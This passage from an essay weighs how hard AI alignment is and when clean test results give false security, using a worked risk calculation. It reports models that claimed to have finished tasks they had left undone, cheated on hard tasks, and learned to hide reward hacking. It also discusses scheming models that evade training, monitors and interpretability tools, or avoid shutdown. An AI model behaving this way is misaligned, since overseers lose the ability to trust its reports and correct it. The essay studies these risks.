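| too weak, and fails silently | clean results | rely on it, mistakenly |

How far clean results should reassure anyone depends on how often a method that is too weak would also produce them. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the method is strong enough change as follows:

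odds after clean tests = odds before × (chance of clean tests if it is strong enough ÷ chance of clean tests if it is too weak).

Suppose an alignment method is initially as likely to be sufficient as it is to be too weak, and a sufficient method always passes the tests. If a weak method would pass one time in ten, passing raises the odds that the method is sufficient to ten to one, or about 91%. If a weak method would always pass, the probability stays at 50%. Developers who assume the first case when the second is true will be 91% confident in the method when they should be 50% confident.

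False security should be greatest where a method removes the signs of misalignment but leaves the cause. Confidence in a sufficient method is correct, and people have less reason to be confident in one that fails openly, although they can still ignore the warning signs, as OpenAI did in May 2026.

A method that works only on present models, as at Martin's level 8, can also create false security even if it hides nothing, because accurate tests of one model may reveal little about the next.

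### The evidence so far

Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that looks for weaknesses in alignment methods, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that he considers most current language models pretty well aligned. If developers only had to train away bad behaviour they can easily detect, he says, alignment would be trivial or about as hard as building the steam engine, and he would not expect them to fail. But he has seen little evidence that rules out alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as solving P versus NP, though he thinks it could come close.

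Like Leike, Hubinger argues that developers have so far met only the easy versions of the alignment problem, because people can still read and judge what models do. The misaligned models that developers have found were also bad at hiding their misalignment. These models wrote their intentions in their visible reasoning, and developers needed only invented scenarios to bring out the misbehaviour.

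In early 2024, Hubinger had described three ways in which training might produce misaligned goals, and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic.

| Source of misaligned goals | Estimate in early 2024 | Assessment in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text, on a large enough scale | 5–10% | 1–5%, because larger models have not developed goals this way |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, but in forms that were easy to detect |
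| Extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Still the greatest worry, and hardly encountered yet |

The second worry arises because a language model can imitate many characters. A weak model can convincingly play a scheming robot from fiction, but it will do badly if it tries to act as a real superintelligence would. A more capable model can play a superintelligence better, so training that rewards success may start to favour that character. If the character is misaligned, it could be much better at concealment than the blackmailing models of 2025.

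Long tasks cause a different problem. A model that learns to run a business for years has reasons to gather money and influence and to avoid being shut down, whatever its final goal. If such a model also wants to protect its goals from further training, it will behave well during training. Hubinger points out that training on results would then put no pressure on those goals, because the results would already be good. This would be the extreme case of a method that removes the signs of misalignment without removing its cause.

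An argument that today's success proves little can become impossible to refute. Hubinger partly avoids this by saying what evidence would matter. He lowered his first estimate when larger models remained predictors, and he thinks researchers can already study the third worry by building misaligned models on purpose. He based his November assessment on how little models were trained on long tasks at the time. By July 2026, OpenAI had a long-running model that failed in ways its tests had missed, although such failures do not by themselves show that a model has long-term goals.

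### Could the steam-engine case still end badly?

In January 2026, *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* responded to Hubinger's confidence about the easy end of the scale. It notes that Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, but Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot did not develop a steam-powered vehicle until 1769. Cugnot left out the brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and reportedly drove into a wall. Inventors could survive mistakes like this, and the essay asks how they would have done if one wrong design had been fatal.

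In one of the essay's scenarios, a company aligns a model that is nearly powerful enough to kill everyone, concludes that its methods work, and moves on to superintelligence. The methods then fail. Small adjustments would fix them, but the tests that caught the earlier model's faults miss the new model's, so nobody makes the adjustments. In another scenario, the company knows how to align its system but skips the work because it fears a competitor. Even if alignment is easy and the methods carry over to superintelligence, the essay's rough estimate of the chance that misalignment causes extinction is 10%.

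Some readers replied that a problem with these features is harder than the steam engine. On one reading of Olah's graph, "steam engine" means that today's methods of training and testing, or others no harder to develop, keep working all the way to superintelligence. A problem where those methods fail at the last step would then be harder than the steam engine. On another reading, the scale measures only the total amount of work, and a problem that needs little work could still allow only one attempt. One reader also asked how the possibility of a new fault at each step supports the claim in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* that a fatal one is likely.

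Much of this dispute is about what "difficulty" means. The company that skips alignment work is dangerous under any definition, but it doesn't skip the work out of a false sense of security. The company that moves on to superintelligence does feel falsely secure, because it treats its success with the last model as proof that the same methods will work on the next.

### What later assessments add

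In March 2026, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* reported that models were becoming better aligned as they became more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the higher stakes. Its most encouraging observation is that developers have arguably gone beyond what reliable human supervision can achieve and are still improving alignment, partly by using models to monitor other models. Hubinger had written four months earlier that people could still read what models were doing and understand it. Both can be right, because people may understand any part of the record they read even if the whole record is far too long for them to read.

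This kind of monitoring relies on the fact that today's models do little scheming or colluding. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, models already understand their situation so well that, if they started scheming, people would struggle even to measure their alignment. Scheming would therefore make the monitoring less effective and its failure harder to notice.

Ryan Greenblatt is less impressed by current models' behaviour. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), he describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult tasks whose results were hard to check. The models often claimed to have finished when they had left parts undone, and on very hard tasks they quite commonly cheated without making that clear. When he asked directly whether they had followed all the instructions, they usually admitted they had not. His tasks were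 unusual, and he does not think the models were deliberately sabotaging his work. He suspects training rewarded them for appearing to succeed.

Greenblatt thinks models are improving faster at producing work that looks good than at producing work that is good. He gives about a 70% chance that the particular faults he saw will be greatly reduced within a year. But he expects similar faults to persist in work that even experts find hard to judge, because developers fix the faults they can easily notice and measure.

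Companies choose the training methods whose models behave best in use. According to Greenblatt, this favours models that exploit flaws in their training but do not show it afterwards, such as scheming models. Open failures can therefore turn into silent ones. How visible failures are may depend on how developers respond to the ones they have already seen, as well as on how hard alignment is.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a reader who works at an AI company and sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" objected to the essay's mood more than to its specific claims. Some of the disagreement about current models may therefore be about emphasis.

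Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of learning from human feedback, was more pessimistic in lectures he gave in November 2026. Christiano (2026) explains in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. He thinks no available remedy is reliable yet, and that the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast as they could.

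Optimists also expect checking to become harder. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* compares the later stage to raising a score on a test that developers cannot see and do not fully trust. Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods for overseeing more capable systems had worked better than he expected, but that many things start to break down once models far exceed human ability.

Some of the danger may come from models that behave well almost all the time. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that current AI systems do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If they do, he puts the chance that early superintelligences will too at 80%, or 72% for both. He still thinks the risk of an existential catastrophe from misalignment would be above 10%, because such systems would misbehave on a tiny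 minority of inputs. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed, saying most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have large unintended goals. Testers would find the misalignment RohanS describes harder to notice, because a random sample of conversations would look almost perfect.

In October 2026, The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reported that Stuart Russell thought alignment might be at the very end of Olah's scale of difficulty. However hard alignment is, GPT-6.1 Astra's failure was at least visible, so OpenAI could cancel its release.

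### A worked example

None of these assessments provides all the probabilities needed to compare a partial method's benefits with its dangers, so the figures here are invented. If alignment is easy, the method is sufficient and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to 1%. If alignment is moderately hard, the method is too weak and visibly fails, so developers rely on other work and the risk stays at 20%. If alignment is very hard, the method is also too weak, but the tests find no problems. These results encourage companies to deploy their systems, which raises the risk from 70% to 90%.

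Someone who gives the three worlds weights of 40%, 40% and 20% calculates the total risk without the method as

0.4 × 15% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 28%.

The table compares this with a more pessimistic set of weights. In the last column, people know the method's limits, so clean tests do not encourage them to deploy and the risk in the hard world stays at 70%.

| Weights (easy, middling, hard) | Without the method | With the method | With the method, limits known |
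|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 28% | 26.4% | 22.4% |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 39% | 44.2% | 36.2% |

The method is the same in both rows, and only the beliefs about difficulty have changed. If E and H are the weights on the easy and hard worlds, the method changes the total risk by

20H − 14E

percentage points. It therefore helps only if the easy world is more than about 1.4 times as likely as the hard one. The weight on the middling world does not matter, because the method makes no difference there. If that weight stays at 40%, the method starts to do harm once the hard world's weight passes about 25%.

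Clean test results should change the weights. In this example, they rule out the middling world, where the method would have failed openly, but they do not help anyone tell the easy world from the hard one. With the pessimistic weights, the hard world remains twice as likely as the easy one, so its probability rises from 40% to 67%. Someone who started with those weights should therefore worry more about being in the hard world after seeing perfect results. With the updated weights, the chance of catastrophe is about 60% if the results encourage deployment and 47% if they do not.

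This is an extreme case of Anthropic's warning, and it assumes that the method always passes in the hard world. If it passed only one time in ten there, clean tests would make the easy world five times as likely as the hard one, even with the pessimistic weights. Better tests are valuable partly because they could reduce how often the method passes in the hard world.

The result also depends heavily on how much extra deployment the clean tests cause. With the pessimistic weights, the method does net harm only if it raises the hard-world risk from 70% to above 77%. With the other weights, the threshold is 98%. The evidence on risk compensation is too mixed to say how large the effect would be among AI companies.

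Publishing a method's limits does not guarantee the figures in the last column either. If companies heed the warning only enough to halve the extra risk, the hard-world figure is 80% and the total with the pessimistic weights is 40.2%, still slightly worse than having no method. The method is worth having only if the warning removes about two thirds of the extra risk.

### Working on every margin

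People have to choose what to work on before they know how hard alignment is. According to Martin, Olah suggests advancing any method beyond the present margin of safety research, meaning work that would not otherwise get done and that reduces the risk in some scenarios. As researchers solve the easier cases, the margin moves towards the harder ones.

Anthropic takes a similar "portfolio approach". It concentrates on intermediate scenarios, where it thinks research can make the most difference, but also wants work that would help in the easy and hard cases. One argument for this is that later methods often build on earlier ones. Scalable oversight, for example, will probably use AI systems that have learned from human feedback, so researchers may need learning from human feedback even if it is not enough on its own.

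Olah's rule is incomplete if it counts only the scenarios in which a method helps. The method in the example lowers the risk in the easy world, so it would satisfy the rule with either set of weights, even though it raises the total risk with one of them. Martin leaves open whether the rule is right. He thinks uncertainty about the difficulty of alignment equally weakens the claim that work on methods such as Constitutional AI does more harm than good and the claim that such work must be beneficial.

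The result also depends heavily on the condition that nobody else would do the work. Human feedback makes products more useful, so companies will develop it whether or not safety researchers help. A researcher who refuses to improve it therefore does not produce the outcome in the "without" column. The researcher can still make the method's limits known, which in the example lowers the total risk by 4 percentage points with the first weights and 8 with the second. Making the limits known does not raise the risk in the example under any choice of weights, although in reality a published weakness may also help an attacker.

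Anthropic calls the development of new alignment methods "alignment capabilities" and the study of how well they work "alignment science", and expects to depend more on the second if alignment proves hard. In a pessimistic scenario, it hopes to collect evidence that would persuade the world to stop, and says that the failure of its methods would be a key sign of such a scenario. But it warns that this sign might not appear until very powerful systems exist. Alignment science therefore has to find failures that ordinary tests would miss.

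Hubinger hopes to do this with tools that read models' internal activity. A more capable model may get better at acting aligned during a test, but he sees no clear reason why it should get better at not thinking about the fact that it is acting. If he is right, these tools could expose many failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, which would make a middling or moderately hard problem much less dangerous. At Martin's level 7, however, systems learn to hide from such tools. Developers would then see no warning signs in either the tests or the internal readings, and would have even more reason to trust a misaligned model.
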